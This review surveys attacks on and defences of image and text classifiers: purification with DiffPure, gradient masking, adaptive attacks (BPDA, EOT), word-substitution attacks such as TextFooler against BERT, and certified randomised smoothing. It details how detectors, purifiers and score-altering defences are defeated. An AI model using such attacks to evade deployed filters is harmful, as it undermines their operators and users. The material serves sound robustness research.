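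These steps help against an attacker who doesn't account for them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran PGD with a budget of 4/255 against an ordinary classifier of ImageNet-style photographs. The attack succeeded on every picture without a defence, on 31.4% after a blurring filter and on 19.4% after strong JPEG compression. The compression also made the classifier get about a tenth of the unaltered pictures wrong, although it had classified all of them correctly before.

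### Detectors

A detector relies on some trait that separates altered pictures from ordinary ones, and Wu and colleagues sort detectors by that trait. Some measure unusual patterns in the classifier's internal signals. Others estimate how well a picture fits the distribution of ordinary pictures. MagNet, for instance, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained only on ordinary pictures, and MagNet rejects any picture it reconstructs badly. A third group relies on unstable predictions. In feature squeezing, the defender simplifies the picture, for example by reducing the number of colour levels, and treats a large shift in the prediction as a sign of an attack.

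Companies that offer a classifier online can also watch for long series of very similar pictures, which an attacker without access to the model's weights often has to submit. This requires a record of past queries, which Wu and colleagues note still takes a lot of storage.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and defeated all of them. Their method was to write a new loss function that included the detector. With a fixed budget, the idea looks like this:

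maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · D(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D is the detector's score for "altered", and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If the detector is itself a neural network, the attacker can follow its gradient just as easily as the classifier's. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the detectors relied on traits of the examples that existing attacks happened to produce, rather than traits inherent in adversarial examples.

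### Gradient masking

Cleaning steps often fail because they only mask gradients, which means they leave the adversarial examples in place but make the gradient useless for finding them. An attack that follows the gradient, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), then stalls or moves in unhelpful directions, and the failed attack makes the defence look robust.

JPEG's rounding masks gradients. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded numbers unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and it is undefined at the few points where a number jumps. Random steps also mask gradients, because a direction that raises the loss for one random draw may lower it for the next. In a very long chain of computations, the gradient can also shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large on the way back to the pixels.

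Evaluators get round the rounding problem with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. They run the picture through the real defence to compute the loss, but when they compute the gradient they replace the troublesome step with a smooth one that behaves similarly. If a cleaning step c changes a picture only a little, the simplest replacement is to pretend that it does nothing:

∇ₓ L(f(c(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), taken at z = c(x)

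For randomness, they use expectation over transformation, or EOT. At each attack step, they draw the random numbers ω several times and average the gradients:

(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(c(x; ωₖ)), y)

The attack then looks for a change that fools the classifier on average over the draws. Evaluators can combine the two methods if a defence both rounds and randomises.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat models the designers had stated. The two defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training.

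BPDA and EOT were already standard tools by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences. They chose defences that were instructive, so the result does not show how often defences fail in general.

### Cleaning a picture with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a generative model that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean pictures before classification. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

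1. Shrink the picture's values slightly and add random noise: x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step until it reaches a clean picture.
3. Give this picture to an ordinary classifier.

α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the defender adds more noise. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues added noise until the image was a tenth of the way through the diffusion model's process of turning it into pure noise. With a common noise schedule, this makes α about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of around 40 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, five times the largest change that an attacker limited to 8/255 can make to any value.

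The noise should hide the attacker's faint pattern while leaving the large shapes visible. The diffusion model has learned from ordinary pictures, so it should fill in ordinary detail around those shapes. Nie and colleagues proved part of this argument, showing that the distributions of attacked and clean pictures keep getting closer as the noise increases, until they are identical. But this would also be true if the noise destroyed both kinds of picture, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier will recognise the result.

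The defender therefore has to choose how much noise to add. In Nie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. Increasing the noise from 7.5% to 10% of the way to pure noise lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised accuracy under an attack with BPDA and EOT from 77.43% to 81.40%.

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, which did more damage, Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%, about five points higher than the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data. DiffPure also did well against changes that adversarial training handles badly. In one comparison, a network trained on L-infinity attacks had a robust accuracy of 49.0% under those attacks, 19.2% under L2 attacks with a budget of 1, and 4.8% under an attack that slightly bends the image.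 DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. If these results had held up, designers would have had a defence that worked without retraining and without guessing the attack in advance.

### What better gradients did to the figures

Nie and colleagues knew about masked gradients and tried to attack the whole system. Computing a gradient through the denoising process normally takes a lot of memory, because the intermediate results of every step have to be stored. They used the adjoint method instead, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process and needs little storage. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but in practice the result depends on how accurately a numerical solver handles the equation.

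Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradients directly. When the full process did not fit into memory, they attacked a version that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for DiffPure and three other cleaning methods. Two of these, GDMP and ADP, also use diffusion or a closely related process.

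| Defence | Earlier way of computing gradients | Accuracy with earlier gradients | Accuracy with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA, which had exposed weaknesses in many earlier defences, was too weak against those that use diffusion models. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a diffusion model redraws much of the picture. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change a picture, so an evaluator can treat them as if they did nothing, but that approximation is inaccurate for a diffusion model.

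AutoAttack also overestimated DiffPure's robustness. Even with the better gradients, DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. AutoAttack has a version for models with random components, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that Nie and colleagues had found this version sometimes weaker than the standard one.

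*ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with full gradients and many random draws, and estimated its robustness at 45.83%, within about a point of Lee and Kim's estimate. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes another successful attack on diffusion purifiers, designed to handle unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness. Together, these results are strong evidence that the original 70.64% was far too high. By the lower estimates, DiffPure with an ordinary classifier is roughly as robust as the first PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and far less robust than the best adversarially trained ones.

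A cleaning step can even make a classifier less accurate under attack. SODEF, another method that Lee and Kim retested, had an accuracy of 49.28% under AutoAttack with full gradients, while its underlying classifier alone reached 53.69%.

### How much of the rest is luck?

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves attacked pictures further from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the originals was about 1.08 before cleaning and 3.64 after. This contradicts the usual explanation for DiffPure's remaining robustness, which is that the diffusion model brings an attacked picture back towards the original.

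Most of that movement was random. The random draws affected the cleaned picture about 170 times as much as differences between the inputs did. But when Liu and Wei fixed the draws and cleaned many slightly different versions of one picture, the versions' typical distance from their centre fell from about 1.0 to 0.24. So part of the robustness is real, because the diffusion model shrinks small differences, including an attacker's. The rest comes from the attacker not knowing which random numbers the defence will draw. Liu and Wei argue that EOT doesn't fully solve this problem for the attacker, because the averaged direction can differ a good deal from the best direction for any particular draw.

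They cite a test in which DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew the random draws. There was an early sign of this in Nie and colleagues' original results, where a version of their method with deterministic denoising scored 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the random version.

The right figure depends on the threat model. A defender may legitimately keep freshly drawn random numbers secret, so about 46% is the fairer estimate for an attacker with a single attempt, though it is still an upper bound. An attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly gets a new draw each time. The 16.8% figure is a better measure of how well the cleaning itself works.

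DiffPure does worse still if the attacker isn't limited to tiny changes per pixel. The DiffBreak attack makes smooth, broad changes and limits them by a measure of perceptual similarity. In tests reported in *TARO* (2026), it reduced the robust accuracy of a DiffPure variant on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 46%, because the threat model is different. But the result counts against one of the main arguments for purification, which was that it would work against kinds of change nobody had planned for.

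### A defence that lies about its scores

A similar failure came to light in 2026 in Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence that changes neither the picture nor the classifier's weights. AAA was meant to stop black-box attackers who can see a model's scores. Such an attacker makes random changes to a picture and keeps each one that shrinks the margin, which is the original class's lead over its strongest rival. AAA alters the scores before returning them. It divides the range of possible margins into short intervals and, within each interval, reports a larger margin when the true one gets smaller. The attacker therefore discards useful changes and keeps useless ones. The predicted label stays the same, so clean accuracy doesn't fall.

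An attacker who knows this can do the reverse and keep the changes that seem to make the attack worse. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a classifier called RegNet-Y, whose accuracy was 79.9% under the standard attack and 17.5% under the reversed one. AAA also has a second version, designed in anticipation of this weakness, in which the reported margin follows a wavy curve that misleads the attacker sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. Fu and colleagues attacked this version by searching in one direction until progress stopped and then switching, which reduced its accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%.

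Both versions were still better than no defence, which left the classifier with 3.1% accuracy under the standard attack. But ranking the defences by their results against that attack gave the wrong order, because the first version of AAA scored best and was in fact the weakest. A much simpler defence, which adds a little random noise to each picture, kept accuracy at 49.8% or higher under all four tactics that Fu and colleagues tried.

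Their replacement for AAA breaks the reported margin into many short, disconnected pieces, so that neither direction of search is reliable for long. Its lowest accuracy across the four tactics was 66.3%. It does not protect against attackers who use only the predicted label. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also mislead attackers, but use the classifier's gradients to choose which false scores to return. They avoid randomness because an attacker can average it out with more queries. Both groups tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but they chose those attacks themselves, and the history of AAA is a reason to wait for independent tests.

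### Rules for a credible test

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that high robust accuracy can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the number alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers have drawn up rules to distinguish the two, mostly in response to the failures above.

The first requirement for an evaluation is to attack the whole system, including any cleaning step or detector, with an attack designed for it. For diffusion purifiers, Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT instead of AutoAttack, and direct gradients wherever memory allows. If it doesn't, evaluators should attack a shortened process before resorting to the adjoint method. Other evaluators save memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest, which keeps the gradient exact. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows this approach with 200 attack steps and 20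 random draws per step.

That makes 4,000 gradient computations per picture, each through the entire purifier. Because this takes so much computation, both Nie and colleagues and Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy on only 512 pictures. At that sample size, an accuracy near 47% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so small differences between purifiers may be due to chance.

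Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed signs that a defence is masking gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- The attack fails on some pictures even with an unlimited budget, although an attacker could then replace the picture entirely.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
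- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

These checks take little compute, and an attack that fails any of them has something wrong with it. An attack can still be weak even if it passes them all. The results for AAA show why evaluators should try several attacks and report the lowest accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues add that testing at a single budget gives too little information. They recommend plotting how accuracy falls as the budget grows, because the curves of two models can cross. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking.

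### Attackers who don't know about the cleaning

Purification is much more useful against attackers who have not prepared for it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the PGD attack that always fooled the undefended classifier succeeded on only 6.0% of pictures after DiffPure. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) likewise found that DiffPure restored much of a classifier's accuracy against AutoAttack when the attack ignored the purifier. A defender who mainly expects people to reuse adversarial pictures made against public classifiers could reasonably use DiffPure if speed isn't critical. Nie and colleagues themselves considered it too slow for real-time tasks.

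But an attacker can overcome this advantage without knowing much about the purifier. Wang and colleagues built a second attack using a small stand-in purifier with only three denoising steps. The attack had no access to the tested purifiers' gradients and couldn't query them. Its pictures fooled the classifier 63.6% of the time after DiffPure and 82.2% of the time after JPEG compression. Across eight purifiers, its average success rate was about 79%, compared with about 16% for the unprepared attack. The attack took 2.3 minutes per picture.

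The stand-in purifier has to be reasonably strong. When Wang and colleagues used a blurring filter instead, the attack succeeded on only 7.4% of pictures cleaned by DiffPure. Their attacker also had the exact classifier, which the operator of a private system would not normally reveal. Keeping the purifier secret gives little protection if the classifier is public, but these experiments do not show how much it would give if both were private.

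Even a purifier that stops most attacks may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can prepare several variants of a picture and test them in private before using one in public. If a defence stopped 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Researchers have extended diffusion purification to text and to vision-language models, where it has faced much less scrutiny. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken the two main diffusion purifiers for text or CoDefend, their multimodal counterpart. No published adaptive attack had broken DiffPure, which purifies images, until evaluators computed better gradients.

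## How are text classifiers trained to withstand changed words?

Attackers usually fool a text classifier by swapping whole words. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, replaces words with near-synonyms one by one, starting with those that matter most to the prediction, until the label changes. Its usual target is BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters that developers fine-tune for tasks such as sorting news by topic. On AG News, a dataset of short news items in four topics, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. On IMDB, a dataset of long film reviews, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing only about 6% of the words.

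Most defences adapt the min-max training that designers use for images, and they differ mainly in where they look for the worst change.

### Training on attacked texts

The simplest defence is to attack the training texts, give the successful adversarial examples their original labels and train the classifier on them as well. A word attack can take hundreds of queries per text, so defenders often generate the examples once, in advance, instead of repeating the attack at every update as they do for images. The added examples are therefore ones that fooled an earlier version of the classifier, and they include only the kind that one attack can find.

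Researchers disagree about how much training on altered texts helps. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a training set of 9,595 short film reviews and found no significant change in robustness, contradicting Jin and colleagues' earlier result. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, found an improvement that levelled off at around three or four altered copies of each text.

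### Noise on the word vectors

Designers can avoid the search through words by running PGD on the embedding vectors instead. If X holds the vectors of all the words in a text, the training attack adds noise δ to X and adjusts it over several steps:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · g / ‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise, α is the step size, and the projection Π keeps the total length of the noise within ε. This training requires neither a list of synonyms nor knowledge of the attacker's method. FreeLB is a faster variant that updates the weights using the gradients from all the steps, not just the last. Wang and colleagues found that, with five steps, PGD training took 3.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and FreeLB took 2.6 times as long.

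The noisy vectors rarely match any word in the vocabulary, so an attacker usually could not submit them as text. Designers first used this training mainly to improve classifiers' accuracy on ordinary text, and they kept the noise very small, with ε around 0.01.

### Training over a word's synonyms

Two other methods, DNE and ASCC, fit the noise to the swaps that an attacker can make. For a word with vector e₀ and synonyms with vectors e₁ to eₖ, they train on points of the form

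v = a₀e₀ + a₁e₁ + … + aₖeₖ

where the weights a are never negative and add up to 1. The region of all such points contains the original word, every synonym and everything between them, so the training attack can move through it smoothly by following the gradient. If the classifier gave the right label throughout these regions, for all the words in a text at once, no combination of swaps from the list could fool it. Training makes this more likely but doesn't ensure it, and the attacker may use words that aren't on the defender's list.

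### Eleven defences under the same rules

Designers had tested these defences against attackers with different synonym lists, query limits and freedom to change words, so their results were not comparable. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) therefore tested eleven defences of BERT under the same rules. The attacker could choose from at most 50 substitutes per word and could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item, or 10% in an IMDB review, which is almost five times as long. The altered text had to be at least 0.84 similar to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. The attacker's total queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text, and the defenders could not see the attacker's synonym list.

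The table shows accuracy for BERT alone and for eight of the defences. BERT-Attack, a second substitution attack, uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context. SAFER and RanMASK average the classifier's scores over many randomly altered copies of a text, and both also come with proofs of robustness.

| Defence | AG News, unaltered | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler |
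|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
| PGD on word vectors | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% |

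Training on attacked texts doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, from 19.1% to 38.6%. FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' version of FreeLB with much larger noise, did best, at 51.5%. It also raised clean accuracy slightly, whereas adversarial training for images usually lowers it by several points. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, FreeLB++ did slightly worse than FreeLB and almost eight points worse than RanMASK. Li and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts, so the margin of error is up to three points either way, and some of the smaller differences between defences may be due to chance.

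DNE and ASCC did poorly partly because their synonym lists differed from the attacker's. When Li and colleagues gave them the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Yet about 70% of the words on the defenders' original list were also on the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. A real attacker can use any list, so the lower accuracies are the fairer measure.

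Li and colleagues also found something close to the gradient masking that misled evaluators of image defences. SAFER can average the scores of its random copies, as in the table, or count how many copies favour each label and report the shares as its confidence. Counting votes raised its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 31.8% to 78.6%. The copies nearly always agree, so the reported confidence stays close to 100% and doesn't show which swaps bring TextFooler closer to success. Li and colleagues attributed the gain to this loss of information and recommended that researchers average the scores when they compare defences.

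### Why larger noise helped

FreeLB++ leaves out the projection Π, so the noise can grow by up to α at each step and only the number of steps limits its length. In a separate experiment on AG News, Li and colleagues kept the projection and varied ε. FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler attack rose from 30.5% at ε = 0.01 to 36.1% at ε = 0.1 and 45.8% at ε = 1.

Real attackers swap words and never add noise to a vector, but a swap still changes the vector the classifier receives. The distance between the old and new vectors is probably much greater than 0.01. Training with very small noise stays too close to the original word to prepare the classifier much for a synonym, while larger noise covers more of the space that swaps can reach.

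Li and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar explanation. With few steps, training explores too small a region to prepare the classifier for a strong attack. With too many steps, the noisy vectors no longer resemble the original text, and accuracy falls on both altered and unaltered texts. For FreeLB++, accuracy on unaltered texts peaked at 5 steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30.

Designers can choose whichever value of ε works best for word vectors, because there it is only a training setting. For images, ε also describes the attack that the defence has to withstand.

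This explanation doesn't cover all the results. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB's accuracy did not rise with the noise. It was 43.6%, 40.0% and 42.5% for the same three values of ε. But PGD training improved with larger noise under both attacks. The benefit of larger noise seems to depend also on the training method and the attack.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

In all these scores, a changed label counts as the classifier's mistake, even if a reader would have changed the label too. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge customer and film reviews, some of them altered by nine word-substitution attacks. The participants gave 71.86% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered ones. They also identified 60.3% of the altered reviews as the work of a computer.

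People chose the original label 85.9% of the time for reviews altered by TextFooler, which is not significantly different from the rate for unaltered reviews. For BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to suggest substitutes, they did so only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing between positive and negative. A likely reason is that a word can fit the context without being a synonym. For example, "bad" fits almost anywhere that "good" does.

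That is compatible with the low ratings for meaning that Morris and colleagues' readers gave TextFooler's texts, because the two studies measured different things. A review can lose much of its detail and become clumsy while remaining clearly positive. If all that matters is whether the review is positive or negative, most of TextFooler's successes are real errors by the classifier.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They had people judge individual substitutions, then used a probabilistic analysis to draw conclusions about whole attacks. A standard that requires every swap to be acceptable gets stricter with each additional swap. For example, if readers accepted each swap with a probability of 80%, independently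 of the others, they would accept all ten swaps in only about one in nine texts.

People also find it hard to write good adversarial texts. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), crowdworkers who chose substitutions by hand did no better than automated attacks once their texts had to keep the sentiment and stay grammatical and natural. They picked more common words than the algorithms did, and closer synonyms than most of the algorithms did. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), hand-picked substitutions increased the number of grammatical errors in 34.7% of the texts.

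The rules for the attacker can affect the score more than the defence does. Under the stricter limits that Morris and colleagues set, TextFooler's success rate against an undefended BERT on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. A classifier that labels 92% of unaltered reviews correctly would still label roughly 79% correctly under that attack. With FreeLB++, the best defence in the benchmark, accuracy on the same collection was 45.3% under looser rules. Morris and colleagues required a sentence similarity of 0.98, while the benchmark required 0.84, although the two scales may not match exactly. The benchmark is still useful for comparing defences, but its figure of 10.3% for an undefended BERT on IMDB is a poor guide to how often BERT fails on reviews that a careful reader would consider unchanged.

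How strict the rules should be depends on the attacker's aims. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a fake news story has to convince people after it gets past the filter, so garbled wording defeats its purpose. Morris and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which people share an illegal copy of a document. The readers know the text has been altered and don't mind, as long as they can still understand it.

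### Correcting and detecting altered words

A spelling corrector processes the text before the classifier does and replaces unknown words with the ones the writer probably intended. This helps against misspellings and similar tricks. Goyal and colleagues mention a case in which extra full stops and spaces lowered the toxicity scores from Google's Perspective service. But TextFooler's substitutes are all real words, so a spelling corrector finds nothing to correct. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) describes both spelling and grammar checkers as ineffective against word-level attacks.

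Other defenders look for words that seem out of place. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, noticed that a public language model called ELECTRA had already learned a very similar task. During its training, a second model replaced some of the words in each text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA had to identify the replacements. RTD-Guard uses it without further training:

1. ELECTRA estimates, for each word, the probability that it is a replacement.
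2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious words.
3. The classifier processes the text with and without the masks. If its confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3, RTD-Guard flags the text as altered.

An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. The classifier then labelled the item world news instead of science and technology, with a confidence of 0.54. When RTD-Guard masked most of the altered phrase, the classifier labelled the item science and technology again, with a confidence of 0.96. Masking an unaltered text usually changes the classifier's output much less, because the text's most unusual words tend to be names and rare terms that contribute little to the prediction.

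When its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts, RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of TextFooler's examples on AG News and 98.1% of BAE's. A simpler detector, which measures how improbable a text is according to the language model GPT-2, caught 69.5% and 23.0% respectively. This false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if attacks were rare. If one text in a hundred were adversarial, more than 90% of RTD-Guard's warnings would be false.

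Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who targets only the classifier, and they report no adaptive test. Such a test would be easy to set up because ELECTRA is public. The attacker could discard every substitute that ELECTRA flags, just as TextFooler already discards those that change the sentence too much. Having fewer usable words would make the attack harder, but the published results don't show by how much. In the closest test, RTD-Guard caught every AG News example produced by Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. That version avoids bad grammar and distant synonyms, but it isn't designed to evade the detector.

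### Newer ways to train the classifier

Bouri and Saoud reduce the classifier's sensitivity directly instead of training it on altered inputs. For a part of the network, F, they compute a growth-bound matrix M. Each entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input j. If the inputs change by δ, the outputs can then change only by a limited amount:

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ|

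Adding the sum of all the entries in M to the training loss, with a chosen weight, pushes the network to react less to any change in its word vectors. In a recurrent network trained on IMDB, this lowered the sum from 96.5 to 45.3. Clean accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training.

Under PWWS, another greedy synonym attack, the recurrent network's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 76.8%, compared with 74.2% for ASCC. The attacker in this test could use only the eight nearest neighbours of each word, so these figures can't be compared with those of the 2021 benchmark. For BERT, however, Bouri and Saoud do compare their results with the benchmark's. In their table, accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler is 90.6% for their method and 45.3% for FreeLB++. They measured the first figure on 500 reviews with TextFooler's default settings, but took the second from Li and colleagues' benchmark.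 Their figure for BERT without a defence also comes from the benchmark, so the table doesn't show how much of the 90.6% is due to the new training.

Wang and colleagues' method, PuRe, changes what happens in the last layer of a language model. The vectors of the words in a sentence often share one dominant direction, which Wang and colleagues believe attackers can exploit. PuRe finds this direction, v, and removes it from the matrix X of word vectors:

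X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

A step without trainable parameters then combines the word vectors into a single sentence vector, and designers fine-tune the model as usual. This takes only 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. On SST-2, a collection of short film reviews, PuRe raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.32% to 30.37%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.09% to 90.88%. The best of nine other defences reached 18.07%, but FreeLB++ was not among them. The gain was much smaller for Qwen2.5, a more recent language model. Removing one direction raised its accuracy from 5.66% to 9.06%, and removing three raised it to 13.18%.

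Some of PuRe's robustness comes from randomness. To save time, Wang and colleagues estimate v with a method that draws random numbers. When they calculated v exactly, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.37% to 24.49% on SST-2. On MRPC, where the classifier decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, it fell from 17.22% to 3.86%, hardly better than the 2.32% of an undefended BERT. The exact version was also less accurate on unaltered pairs, so the random numbers may do more than confuse the attacker. But an attacker could weaken any protection that comes from unsteady scores by submitting each candidate text several times and averaging the results, as evaluators do for randomised image defences.

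Both teams used standard attacks from public libraries, and neither reports an attack designed against its own defence. Wang and colleagues note that the library they used, TextAttack, has little support for attacks published after 2021.

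## Which defences for images and text come with a proof?

If its proof is correct, a certified defence holds against every change the proof covers, including changes found with the better gradients that defeated many of the cleaning steps for images. Other changes may still defeat it. Researchers obtain such proofs mainly through randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and interval bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. Both methods were first used on images and later on text, where it is harder to choose a useful set of changes for the proof to cover.

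### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to every colour value, passes the noisy copy to f, repeats this many times and returns the class that f chose most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for this method before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one. Suppose f gives the most common class to a share of at least p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half. Then g returns the same class after any change with an L2 length below

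R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. For a noise level of σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius R is about 0.64. A higher p gives a larger radius, and so does more noise, as long as f can still recognise the picture.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the top class to a share p of the noisy copies, the one that suffers most from a change δ is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to δ. Its share for the top class falls to

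Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With the numbers above, a change of length 0.3 could lower the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a change of length 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the vote may change. Since f might be that linear classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so it holds for networks of any size.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it:

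1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p from the count that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Computing a prediction with a radius took 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but g then abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can also cause abstentions with a change slightly shorter than R, which leaves the top class only just ahead.

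The number of sampled copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the defender can only conclude that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 3.2σ.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

The vote is only useful if f is accurate on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on them. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 128 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. In a later variant, denoised smoothing, a diffusion model first removes the noise from each copy in a single step, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. This resembles DiffPure, but the vote over thousands of copies adds a proof.

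The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a system classifies correctly with a proven radius of at least the stated length. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured these figures in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, using 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. The first three columns of figures are for denoised smoothing with the same amount of noise for every picture, and the last is for their own method.

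| Dataset and L2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 86.61% | 73.49% | 47.98% | 70.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 57.02% | 49.46% | 32.17% | 45.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 35.30% | 38.20% | 25.16% | 34.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.25 | 0.00% | 19.54% | 14.49% | 17.84% |
| ImageNet, 0 | – | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | – | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
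| ImageNet, 1.0 | – | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | – | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | – | 0.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

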